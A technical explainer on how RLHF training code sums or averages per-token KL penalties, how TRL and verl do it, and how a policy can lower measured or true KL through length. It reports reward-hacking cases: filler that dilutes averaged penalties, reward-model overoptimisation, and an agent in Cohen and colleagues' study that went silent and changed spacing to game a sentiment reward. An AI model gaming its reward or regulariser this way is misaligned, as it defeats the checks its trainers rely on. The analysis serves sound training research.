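# How per-token KL penalties are added up over a response, and whether a policy can lower them by changing its length

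## The KL penalty and how it is measured token by token

Engineers add a KL penalty to a language model's training to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the distributions are over whole responses of any length, but training code computes a value for each token and then combines the values over the response. The way it combines them changes what the penalty restrains.

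### Policy, reference model and reward

A language model treats text as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To produce a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, a program repeatedly draws a token from the model's distribution and appends it to the text, stopping when it draws the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. A response is therefore a string $y_1, \dots, y_T$ whose last token is EOS. Its length $T$ is random, so the same prompt can yield a response of twelve tokens one time and four hundred the next.

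Reinforcement learning adjusts such a model by scoring its responses and raising the probability of those that score well. The score $r(x,y)$ may come from a reward model (a second network trained to predict which responses human raters prefer) or from a program that checks, for example, a mathematical answer. The model being trained is called the policy, $\pi$. It usually starts as a copy of an existing model, and a second, frozen copy serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

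The score alone is a poor guide, because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists the usual symptoms of optimising the score too hard as repeated text, switches of language and too many special characters. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reports another symptom in models trained to summarise Reddit posts. Two of the one-billion-parameter runs drifted to a KL of about 50 and 85, and their summaries had no spaces between words. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred these summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Both runs had a KL penalty throughout. With the paper's coefficient of 0.05, a KL of 85 subtracts 4.25 points of reward, but the gain in score was larger than that.

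The penalty in its present form goes back to Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, who replaced the score with

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

They wanted the extra term to keep the policy varied and to hold it within the range where the reward model was valid. In their style tasks it had another job. Raters judged only the style of a continuation, and the penalty was there to keep the text coherent and on topic. Averaged over the policy's responses, $R$ gives the KL-regularised objective, expected reward minus β times KL:

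$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, which Tang and Munos (2025) give in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* as $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. The probability of each response is its probability under the reference model times a factor that grows with its score, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. As β increases, the score matters less and the solution moves closer to the reference model.

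In some of their experiments, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β, raising it by up to 2% per step when the KL was above target and lowering it by up to 2% when it was below. A KL reading that is too low therefore loosens the penalty. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, recipes now use a small fixed β or, in many reasoning and agent systems, no KL term; GLM-5 and the Kimi models have none. Accurate measurement still matters when β is zero, because engineers watch the logged KL curve for very large values, which usually mean a bug or a broken model.

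### The chain rule for responses of random length

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

This is the true KL. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The order of the arguments matters. With the policy first, the average is over the policy's responses, so the divergence is large where the policy puts probability on text that is unlikely under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of one half each, and the policy always produces the first. The KL is then $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With the arguments swapped, it would be infinite, because the reference model sometimes produces the second response and the policy never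 does.

To get from responses to tokens, write the log-ratio at position $t$ as

$$\ell_t = \log\pi(y_t\mid s_t) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t),$$

where $s_t$ stands for the prompt followed by the prefix, the part of the response already written. As Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, set out, the probability of a complete string is the product of its next-token probabilities and, at the end, the probability of EOS. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. The log-ratio of the whole response is therefore $\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t$, and the last term belongs to the EOS token.

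The remaining step is to take the average. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves the result for a fixed length; a random length needs one more device, which Amini and colleagues supply. Treat EOS as a state that nothing leaves. Once a response has ended, both models "produce" EOS for ever with probability one, the log-ratio there is zero, and the sum can run past the end of the response without changing. Now every response has a position $t$, for any $t$. Hold the prefix before it fixed and average $\ell_t$ over the policy's next token: the result is, by definition, the KL between the two next-token distributions at that prefix. Average over prefixes, add up the positions, and drop the zeros after EOS:

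$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

In a toy example, the vocabulary holds one word and EOS, and at every step the reference model stops with probability 0.5 and the policy with probability 0.8. The next-token KL is 0.193 at every prefix, and the policy's responses average 1.25 tokens, including EOS, so the true KL over full responses is 0.241. Summing the log-ratios gives the same expected value, because EOS contributes $\ln 1.6 = 0.470$ to every response and the word appears 0.25 times on average, contributing $\ln 0.4 = -0.916$ each time. Without the EOS term, the expected sum is −0.229, which cannot be a KL divergence because KL divergence is never negative. The sum must include the EOS term because the decision to stop is part of the policy's behaviour.

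The prefixes in the formula have to come from the policy. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) makes the general point that the chain rule samples prefixes from whichever distribution comes first in the divergence. A prefix that the policy never reaches adds nothing, however much the two models disagree there. What the policy writes therefore affects both how many terms are in the sum and where the code evaluates them.

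### One sampled token per position

Nobody can compute a large model's KL exactly, because that would require summing over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, to write 24-token continuations, and there are roughly $10^{113}$ possible continuations of that length. Training code instead estimates the KL by averaging over a few responses sampled from the policy.

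The next-token KL at each prefix of a sampled response can still be computed exactly, since it takes only a sum over the vocabulary. Amini and colleagues recommend doing this. Their estimator is unbiased, its variance is never higher than that of the plain sampled log-ratio, and they report no additional computational overhead. They also found it missing from the open-source training libraries of the time. Implementations commonly keep only the log-probability that each model assigns to the sampled token at each position. Schulman (2020) explains in *Approximating KL Divergence* that this makes the code simpler than storing the whole distribution.

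Schulman's note also introduced the three formulas that training libraries now use to estimate KL from a sampled log-ratio. In the table, "unbiased" means that the estimate's average over the policy's possible next tokens equals the next-token KL.

| Estimator | Formula | Unbiased as a value? | Can be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $\ell_t$ | yes | yes |
| k2 | $\tfrac12\ell_t^2$ | no | no |
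| k3 | $\ell_t + \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi - 1$ | yes | no |

The k1 value is negative whenever the policy gives the sampled token less probability than the reference model does. These negative values are needed for k1 to average to the true KL divergence, but they make it noisy. The k2 estimator avoids negative values by squaring the log-ratio, which introduces a bias that is tiny when the two distributions are close. For k3, Schulman added a term to k1 that averages zero under the policy and tends to move in the opposite direction from k1. Because $\log z \le z-1$ for every positive $z$, k3 is never negative.

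Schulman compared the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and the bias of k2 was 0.2%. With a true KL of 0.5, the bias of k2 grew to 25%, while k3 stayed unbiased and had the lowest spread of the three. Schulman concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2. Amini and colleagues point out that k3 is not guaranteed to have a lower variance than k1, and that its variance can be unbounded. Rare tokens cause this high variance. If the policy gives a token probability 0.001 and the reference model gives it 0.5, the token appears in about one draw in a thousand, and on that draw k1 is −6.2 and k3 is about 493.

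All of this concerns the value of the KL estimate. Tang and Munos show that an estimate with an unbiased value can still give the wrong gradient, and the gradient determines whether training credits the policy for stopping early.

### Where the rewards sit in a response

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used, treats each token as an action with its own reward. A second network, the value model, predicts the rewards still to come. The reward model scores only complete responses, so the convention is to put its score on the last token and spread the KL penalty over all the tokens. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes this convention.

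Take an invented five-token response, "Lost my keys." followed by EOS, with β = 0.05 and a score of 4.50. (Huang and colleagues print a real example with that score at the EOS token and small KL penalties everywhere else.)

| Token | $\pi$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Log-ratio | KL charge $-\beta\ell_t$ | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.386 | −0.069 | | −0.069 |
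| my | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.182 | −0.009 | | −0.009 |
| keys | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.288 | +0.014 | | +0.014 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.405 | −0.020 | | −0.020 |
| EOS | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.693 | −0.035 | 4.50 | 4.465 |

The log-ratios add up to 2.38 and the rewards to 4.38, which is $R(x,y)$ for the whole response. The rewards can be added without weighting because the discount factor is 1, so later rewards count as much as immediate ones. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reports that OpenAI's original code used this setting. The word "keys" has a small positive reward because the policy made it less likely than the reference model did.

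Here the code subtracts the KL estimate from the reward and treats it as a constant when taking gradients. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this placement, KL in the reward, with KL in the loss, where the code differentiates the estimate directly. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) made KL in the loss popular. It drops the value model, samples a group of responses to each prompt, normalises their scores within the group and gives every token of a response the same credit (*Not all tokens are needed (NAT)*, 2026). The KL estimate enters the loss at each token, and the standard form averages the token terms within each response before averaging over the group. *iGRPO* (2026) and most other versions use the k3 estimate.

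### True KL and measured KL

The five tokens above have a k1 total of 2.38, a k2 total of 1.34 and a k3 total of 0.96. These are measured KLs, which a training run computes from sampled tokens and then penalises or logs, whereas the true KL is an average over every response the policy might give. Averaged over many responses, the k1 and k3 totals converge to the true KL if the code counts every position up to and including EOS and the tokens were sampled from the policy whose probabilities it uses.

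The second proviso is easier to violate than it looks. According to PyTorch's documentation for its k3 function, *k3_kl_token_estimate*, the result on tokens from any other source is still non-negative but estimates neither direction of KL. One way to violate the proviso is to mishandle the sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the next-token distribution. OpenAI's original code applies the temperature both when it samples and when it computes log-probabilities. When Hugging Face computed log-probabilities without it in an informal test, the KL rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, causes a similar problem. Huang and colleagues disabled it because it would otherwise change the log-probabilities from one pass to the next and make the KL penalty unreliable.

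Trainers also differ in how they combine the token values. The trainer documented in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* sums them over each response, which matches the chain rule, and multiplies the sum by β. Other trainers take an average or divide by a fixed constant, and the result can move differently from the true KL even if every token value is exact.

In the first experiments, the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, the code always sampled 24 tokens and continued even if it sampled EOS, so the policy could not change the number of terms in the sum. OpenAI's later summarisation code ended each response at its EOS token, as most systems now do, so training can change the response length $T$. Measured KL can now fall because the policy's next-token distributions have moved back towards those of the reference model, which is the purpose of the penalty. It can also fall because responses have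 become shorter or longer, or have moved to prefixes where the two models happen to agree. Whether the policy has then come closer to the reference model depends partly on what "closer" means, because shorter responses can lower the true KL too, even if the choice to stop is the only change in how the policy continues the prefixes it still reaches.

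## Sum, average and fixed divisor

Each training step yields a batch of $N$ responses of different lengths. $T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, including EOS, and $v_{i,t}$ is the KL value that the code computes at token $t$ of that response. Training libraries combine these values into one number using one of four rules.

| Rule | Value for the batch | What it charges for |
|---|---|---|
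| Sum | $\frac1N\sum_i\sum_t v_{i,t}$ | total divergence per response |
| Sequence mean | $\frac1N\sum_i\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t v_{i,t}$ | divergence per token within a response, with every response counting equally |
| Token mean | $\sum_i\sum_t v_{i,t}\,\big/\,\sum_i T_i$ | divergence per token in the batch, with every token counting equally |
| Fixed divisor | $\frac1N\sum_i\frac{1}{L}\sum_t v_{i,t}$ | total divergence per response, in smaller units |

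The constant $L$ is usually the length limit. In *Lecture 4*, Lambert works through a batch of two responses, five and ten tokens long, in which every token has a loss of 1 except the last of each response, which has a loss of 10. The sequence mean is 2.35, the token mean is 2.2, and a fixed divisor of 10 gives 1.65. The sequence mean gives a token in the short response twice the weight of a token in the long one, while the token mean and the fixed divisor weight all tokens equally.

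### Which rules track the true KL

By the chain rule, the expected value of the sum is the true KL, and with the fixed divisor it is the true KL divided by $L$. Switching between them only rescales β. For example, a coefficient of 0.001 with $L = 3000$ gives the same penalty as a coefficient of about $3.3\times10^{-7}$ on the sum.

In a large batch, the token mean approaches the true KL divided by the average response length, so it is proportional to the true KL only while that average stays constant. If the policy doubles its average response length and the true KL does not change, the token mean halves.

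The sequence mean has no such simple relation to the true KL. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), a paper on answering non-English questions from English documents, states the link as a lemma. For a single response $y$ with summed KL $S(y)$ and mean KL $M(y)$,

$$S(y) = T(y)\,M(y).$$

The true KL is then the expectation of the product $T \cdot M$, which is not the product of the two expectations. Suppose a batch has one response of 10 tokens at 0.5 nats each and another of 1,000 tokens at 0.001 nats each. Their sums are 5 and 1, so the average sum is 3. The sequence mean is 0.2505, and multiplying it by the average length of 505 gives 126.5, about 42 times the correct value. The token mean is 0.00594, and multiplying it by 505 gives 3. An engineer can therefore recover the average sum from the token mean and the average length, but not from the sequence mean and the average length.

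Estimating the KL from sampled tokens also biases the sequence mean. *Distill Where the Student Goes* warns that when length varies, the exact average at each prefix cannot be replaced with the value at the sampled token, because of the random factor $1/T$. In the toy model from the previous section, the next-token KL is 0.193 at every prefix, so the mean over any response is also 0.193. With sampled values, however, the expected sequence mean is 0.321 for k1 and 0.148 for k3. Both estimators are unbiased at each token, and both give the correct expected sum of 0.241. Dividing by $T$ introduces the bias because a token's weight then depends on how soon the response ends after it, which is not independent of the token's sampled value.

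The k1 sequence mean does not even have its minimum at the reference model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the minimum at

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\mu T(y) - 1},$$

where the constant μ makes the probabilities sum to one. It has to be positive, so longer responses gain probability. In the toy model, this policy stops with probability 0.27 against the reference model's 0.5, and its responses average 3.7 tokens instead of 2. Its expected k1 sequence mean is −0.10, lower than the reference model's own zero, although its true KL is 0.41. With exact next-token KLs or with k3, no token value is negative and the reference model does attain the minimum.

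### The coefficient β/T

The lemma also shows that penalising the mean is the same as penalising the sum with a coefficient that shrinks as the response grows, since $\beta M(y) = \frac{\beta}{T}S(y)$. With β = 0.05, each nat of divergence adds 0.0005 to the penalty in a response of 100 tokens and 0.0001 in a response of 500.

This comparison assumes that the score keeps its full size while the KL shrinks, as in an objective of the form "score minus β times mean KL". Many implementations instead put the KL in the loss, next to the reward term at each token, and divide both by the same number. The balance between reward and KL at a given token is then the same under all four rules, and the divisor changes how much each response counts relative to the others. The penalty's value still falls as responses grow. Whether the policy has any incentive to exploit this depends on the gradient as well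 as the value.

### What filler does to each rule

In this example, a response has 100 tokens at 0.05 nats each. The policy then inserts 400 tokens of filler before the EOS token, at only 0.001 nats each because both models can predict the filler almost perfectly, as they might a repeated sentence. The token mean is computed over a batch, so the example also includes three other responses of 50 tokens each, at 0.05 nats per token.

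| Rule | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum for the response | 5.0 | 5.4 | +8% |
| Fixed divisor for the response, $L = 1000$ | 0.0050 | 0.0054 | +8% |
| Sequence mean for the response | 0.05 | 0.0108 | −78% |
| Token mean for the batch of four | 0.05 | 0.0198 | −60% |

The policy has diverged slightly more, yet both averages are much lower. Under the token mean, the filler also reduces the weight of the other three responses. Each one's contribution to the batch value falls from 0.010 to 0.0038, although its text has not changed. The sequence mean averages each response separately, so its batch value falls only to 0.0402.

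Filler lowers the sequence mean whenever its KL per token is below the response's own average, and it lowers the token mean whenever its KL per token is below the batch average. It can never lower the sum if the KL values are exact. The closer the policy is to the reference model, the lower the filler's KL per token must be to reduce either mean, but a policy that has drifted far can lower them with fairly ordinary text.

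The example leaves out the KL from continuing past the response's natural end. Suppose the reference model would have stopped there with probability 0.99, while the policy almost always continues. The first filler token then adds about $\ln 100 = 4.6$ nats. The sum doubles, from 5.0 to 10.0, but the sequence mean is 0.020, still 60% lower than without the filler. Under the mean, a policy could thus make a large change to when it stops and receive a smaller penalty. This kind of padding has appeared in on-policy distillation, where the KL is the whole training signal.

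### The argument for averaging

Averages are easy to dilute, but the usual reason for using them is that a summed penalty ties the strength of regularisation to length. *Distill Where the Student Goes* concludes from its lemma that, with β fixed, summing multiplies the penalty's strength by $T$, and that a sequence mean makes β easier to tune across datasets, models and decoding settings. The paper calls its rule "token-mean", but the rule divides each response's sum by that response's own length, including EOS. Its experiments train small models with a task reward and a KL penalty towards a much larger frozen teacher, which replaces the reference model.

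If a 50-token summary and a 5,000-token mathematical solution both diverge by 0.01 nats per token, their KL sums are 0.5 and 50 nats. With β = 0.05, the summary loses 0.025 points of reward and the solution loses 2.5. If scores run from 0 to 1, the penalty hardly matters for the summary but outweighs any possible score for the solution, so an engineer who moves from one task to the other has to find a new β. If the penalty is averaged over each response's tokens instead, both responses lose 0.0005 points. A summed penalty can also favour short responses within a single task, because they have fewer per-token penalties to add up.

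The reply is that averaging removes the tie to length by no longer measuring the KL between distributions over responses. In this example, the policy that writes the summary is closer to its reference model than the policy that writes the solution. The log-ratio of the whole response averages 0.5 for the summary, and a reader who knew both the policy and the reference model could seldom tell which one had written it. For the solution it averages 50, and the reader could nearly always tell. The sum grows with length because small differences at each token add up to a larger divergence over a long text.

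An engineer may still reasonably prefer to control divergence per token, for instance to keep the prose fluent throughout a response of any length. However, the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective applies to the summed penalty and doesn't generally carry over to the averaged one. *Distill Where the Student Goes* derives the solution only for the summed penalty and uses it as intuition for its own averaged version. When every response has the same length, the two versions differ only by a constant factor in β.

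The paper does recover a weaker guarantee from the length limit. No response exceeds $L_{\max}$ tokens, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le L_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}[M(y)].$$

It combines this with Pinsker's inequality, which implies that, for scores between 0 and 1, the policy's average score differs from the reference model's by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The resulting bound is loose at realistic lengths. With a limit of 1,000 tokens and an average of 0.0108 nats per token, the KL could be as high as 10.8, which gives a bound of 2.3 on a difference that cannot exceed 1. At this length limit, the bound is informative only if the average is below 0.002 nats per token.

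An averaged penalty also does not limit length, and the paper's training recipe has a separate length penalty in the reward "to discourage runaway-length outputs". The KL rule may not be the reason this penalty is needed, since another part of the reward also encourages longer answers by counting how many three-character sequences of the reference answer appear in the response.

A fixed divisor solves much of the tuning problem while keeping the sum. If $L$ is 50 for the summaries and 5,000 for the solutions, a typical response in either task has a value of 0.01, so one β can serve both tasks. Within each task, the penalty remains proportional to the true KL, and filler still raises it. The engineer has to choose $L$ for each task and then keep it fixed, because a divisor that follows the policy's current average length turns the penalty back into a token mean.

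### What the libraries do

Libraries often apply one rule to the entire loss, so the KL term gets whatever rule the engineer chose for the reward term. In *GRPO Trainer*, part of Hugging Face's TRL library, for example, the loss at each token is the reward term minus β times k3, and a setting called the loss type determines how the tokens are combined. The default is the token mean over all tokens that contribute to one update. Other settings use the sequence mean, as in the original GRPO, or a fixed divisor equal to the maximum response length. Another takes the token mean over only one device's share of the batch. With one response per device, this is the same as the sequence mean, so the hardware set-up can change the rule.

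Hugging Face's reasons for these options all concern the reward term, not how to measure KL. The sequence mean gives long, bad responses too small a penalty per token. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, introduced the token mean to correct this, and Dr. GRPO, another variant, introduced the fixed divisor to remove the remaining length bias. The effect on KL rarely matters with TRL's default settings, which set β to 0 and load no reference model.

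How the KL penalty is averaged matters for users who turn it on. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a collection of settings for reproducing published work, has two entries based on DeepSeek-R1. Both set β to 0.001 and allow responses of up to 32,768 tokens. One explicitly selects the sequence mean, while the other keeps the default loss type, which uses the token mean, so the same β produces two different penalties. The entries for DAPO and Dr. GRPO set β to 0, so the choice of mean doesn't affect the KL penalty there.

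ByteDance's training library, verl, implements all four rules in one function. The default is the token mean, as verl's Chinese guide to training settings, *训练配置参数与指标说明*, also states. For the fixed divisor, the code uses the width of the batch's token array unless the user supplies a constant. The code comments advise setting one to keep the normalisation consistent throughout training.

For GRPO, verl's *Config Explanation* recommends putting the KL penalty in the loss, with a coefficient of 0.001 and the k3 estimator, which it calls "low_var_kl". According to *PPO GRPO GSPO DAPO的Loss计算与代码实现*, a Chinese blogger's walkthrough of the code, the same aggregation setting applies to the reward term and the KL term. AgentScope's *trinity.algorithm.kl_fn.kl_fn module* similarly takes the aggregation mode as an argument to its KL loss, and it lists verl and another library, OpenRLHF, as references.

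When KL is in the reward, verl subtracts the penalty from each token's reward as usual, but its GRPO routine then adds up the token rewards over the response. The penalty is therefore a sum even if the loss uses a token mean, so moving the KL from the loss to the reward without changing β can make the penalty hundreds of times larger.

The GRPO routine next subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which can make the size of β irrelevant. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are correct and score the same. Their rewards then differ only in the summed KL penalty. Both the differences and their standard deviation are proportional to β, so β cancels, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A coefficient of 0.001 then has the same effect on the policy as one of 0.1. The library's RLOO routine, which compares each response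 with the average of the others, does not divide by the standard deviation, so β keeps its usual effect.

| Library and setting | Rule for the KL term |
|---|---|
| TRL, PPO | sum, in the reward |
| TRL, GRPO, default loss type | token mean, in the loss (β = 0 unless changed) |
| TRL, GRPO, original loss type | sequence mean, in the loss |
| TRL, GRPO, Dr. GRPO loss type | fixed divisor, in the loss |
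| verl, GRPO or RLOO with KL in the reward | sum, in the reward |
| verl, GRPO with KL in the loss | token mean by default, in the loss |

### Which KL appears in the log

A logged KL is hard to interpret without knowing how the per-token values were combined. For PPO, Hugging Face logs a mean KL and also the part of the reward that does not come from the score, whose absolute value is β times the summed KL. Dividing that absolute value by β gives the KL per response. For GRPO, Hugging Face logs an average "calculated over generated completions", and only when β is not zero. That description could mean a token mean or a sequence mean, so anyone multiplying the logged KL by the logged average length would first need to check the code of the version in use.

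Rules of thumb for KL depend on whether it is measured per response or per token. In Lambert's illustrative ranges for a healthy run, the mean KL climbs gradually from 0 to between 2 and 5, while values over 10, or a curve that stays flat at 0, are warning signs. These figures make sense as nats per response. As nats per token, a KL of 5 would mean that the policy typically gives its chosen token about 150 times the reference model's probability. A run with 5,000-token responses and 0.01 nats per token has a total KL of 50, five times Lambert's warning level, but a per-token plot would show a line close to zero.

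The adaptive controller for β in verl, which follows the design of Ziegler and colleagues, has the same weakness. If an engineer sets a target of 6 nats per response but the code gives the controller the average KL per token, that value will be far too low at every step, and the controller will keep reducing β until the penalty is almost zero.

Some logged figures with "KL" in their names don't measure divergence from the reference model. In verl, "ppo_kl" is a token mean of the log-ratio between the policy that generated the responses and the policy being updated. TRL's PPO trainer logs a similar figure, "approxkl_avg", which Hugging Face cautions is not the same as the KL from the reference model. Both measure how far the policy moves in one round of updates, so they can stay small throughout a run while the policy drifts steadily from its starting point.

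## How shorter or restructured responses lower the true KL

A policy can lower its true KL without matching the reference model's wording more closely. It can stop sooner, so that fewer tokens add to the sum, or it can diverge from the reference model mostly in a few early tokens and follow it from there. Either change alters the distribution over whole responses, so even an exact calculation of the KL would fall. Adding filler, by contrast, lowers the per-token average while the sum rises.

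### Stopping earlier

The numbers in this example are calculated for two invented models. At every step the reference model stops with probability 0.01, so its responses average 100 tokens, including EOS. At first the policy stops with the same probability, but its probabilities for the other tokens differ slightly, and this content drift adds 0.02 nats to the KL for each token before EOS. A response has 99 such tokens on average, so the true KL is 1.98 nats.

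Now the policy doubles its stopping probability to 0.02 and leaves its choice of words alone. The average length falls to 50. The next-token KL now has one part for the decision to stop and another for the choice of word if the response continues. The stopping part is

$$0.02\,\ln\frac{0.02}{0.01} + 0.98\,\ln\frac{0.98}{0.99} \approx 0.0039$$

per step, or about 0.20 over 50 steps. The content part is 49 × 0.02 = 0.98. The true KL is therefore 1.18, about 0.80 less than before, although the policy now differs from the reference model in one more respect.

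| Policy's stopping probability | Average length | KL from stopping | KL from content | True KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| 0.03 | 33 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 1.09 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 1.21 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 1.44 | 0.18 | 1.62 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 2.14 | 0.08 | 2.22 |

Shortening responses lowers the true KL only up to a point. The true KL is lowest at a stopping probability of about 0.03, and by 0.20 it is higher than before the policy shortened its responses. If the content drift is $c$ nats per token, the minimum is where the policy's probability of continuing equals the reference model's times $e^{-c}$, which here is 0.99 × 0.980, or 0.970. With no content drift, $e^{-c}$ is 1, so the true KL is lowest when the policy has the same stopping probability as the reference model.

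When the policy's probability of stopping at each token goes from 0.01 to 0.02, the KL per token rises from 0.0198 to 0.0235, because the stopping decision adds a little KL at each step. A sequence mean or a token mean would therefore rise by 19%, even though the true KL fell by 41%.

### Why the exact solution has no preferred length

It is tempting to conclude that a summed penalty favours short responses as such. The exact solution of the KL-regularised objective says otherwise. With its normalising constant $Z$ written out, the solution that Tang and Munos give is

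$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z.$$

At the solution, two responses to the same prompt with the same score have the same summed log-ratio, even if one has ten tokens and the other a thousand. The score minus β times this log-ratio equals $\beta \log Z$ for every response to the prompt, so the policy cannot gain by moving probability from long responses to short ones.

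Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the reference model is right half the time, and β is 0.05. The exact solution is then right nearly always, and each correct response is about twice as likely as it was under the reference model. Its summed log-ratio is therefore about ln 2, or 0.69, whatever its length. The average per token is 0.014 for a correct response of 50 tokens and 0.00014 for one of 5,000. At the exact solution, drift per token is thus lower in the longer response, whereas the complaint that a sum penalizes long tasks more assumes it is the same in both.

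The solution can still change how long responses are, but only because of the score. If longer responses score higher, it produces more of them. Among responses with equal scores, different lengths have exactly the same relative frequencies as in the reference model.

A penalty on length itself does change those frequencies. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract α points of reward for every token and obtain

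$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(r(y)-\alpha T(y))/\beta}.$$

Their formula also helps explain why there is pressure to shorten responses when nobody has asked for brevity. Suppose the policy has drifted by $c$ nats per token and the drift earns no reward. The proper remedy is to remove the drift, but if training fails to do that, perhaps because the drift is a side effect of updates that raise the score elsewhere, each extra token still lowers the penalized reward by $\beta c$ points on average. The drift then acts like a length penalty with $\alpha = \beta c$. With this value of $\alpha$ in the formula, every token multiplies a response's probability by $e^{-c}$, the same factor as in the stopping example. With β = 0.05 and $c$ = 0.02, the implied penalty is 0.001 points per token.

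Ziegler and colleagues could estimate how much drift earns no reward in practice because one of their tasks used a known score, a classifier's rating of how positive a continuation sounded. They approximated the exact solution by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million training continuations, their policies earned clearly less reward than the exact solution did at the same KL. Further training closed most of the gap, so for a good part of training some of the policy's KL earned no reward. This wasted KL could not push the policy towards shorter text because the continuations had a fixed length.

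Some evidence suggests that the waste should stay modest. Lambert cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach those closest in KL to the starting model. This bias comes from training on the policy's own samples and occurs even without a KL penalty. If so, the pressure to shorten responses should be weaker than in a method without this bias, and it should fade as training converges.

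A policy that writes short responses can still have a high KL. Park and colleagues studied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of ranked responses instead of sampling from the policy and scoring the result. Models trained with their length penalty and a small β had significantly higher KL than models trained with β = 0.5 and no length penalty, even though the average response length was about the same. Across runs, KL and length were only weakly correlated.

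### An unlikely opening and an ordinary continuation

A policy can also keep its responses long and make most terms in the sum zero. Suppose it always begins with an opening that the reference model uses once in 1,000 responses, and then continues exactly as the reference model would. The opening adds ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, to the true KL. Later tokens add nothing because the two models' next-token distributions are identical after that opening, so the total is the same however long the response is.

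The text after the opening may still be a kind that the reference model rarely writes. The policy could instead have produced the same tone or format by slightly changing its word choice throughout the response. At 0.02 nats per token, that would add 10 nats of KL over 500 tokens, about 3 more than using the opening. The opening adds less KL in any response longer than about 345 tokens.

In general, if the reference model shows some behaviour with probability $p$, a policy that always shows it must have a KL of at least $\ln(1/p)$ nats from the reference model. A policy reaches this minimum by sampling only the reference model's responses that show the behaviour, in their original proportions. If one response in 100 shows the behaviour and the rare opening is only one of several ways to produce it, the minimum is 4.6 nats, and always using the opening adds 2.3 nats.

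Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) observed a policy finding such a switch in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The base Mixtral language model played the student and also served as the reference model. A sentiment classifier rewarded the agent based on how positive the student's replies were, and each conversation ended at 256 tokens. The researchers built the policy so that it could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They did this instead of using a penalty because they had found that, with a constant β, the penalty was either too weak to matter or too strong for the agent to learn anything.

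With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish that the teacher says nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once both sides were silent, the reference model also predicted silence, so continuing added very little KL. The agent used more of its budget on a one-time switch from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the 256 tokens. With a budget of 10 nats, it had too little to change the spacing and only partly established the silence, though it used nearly all of the budget trying.

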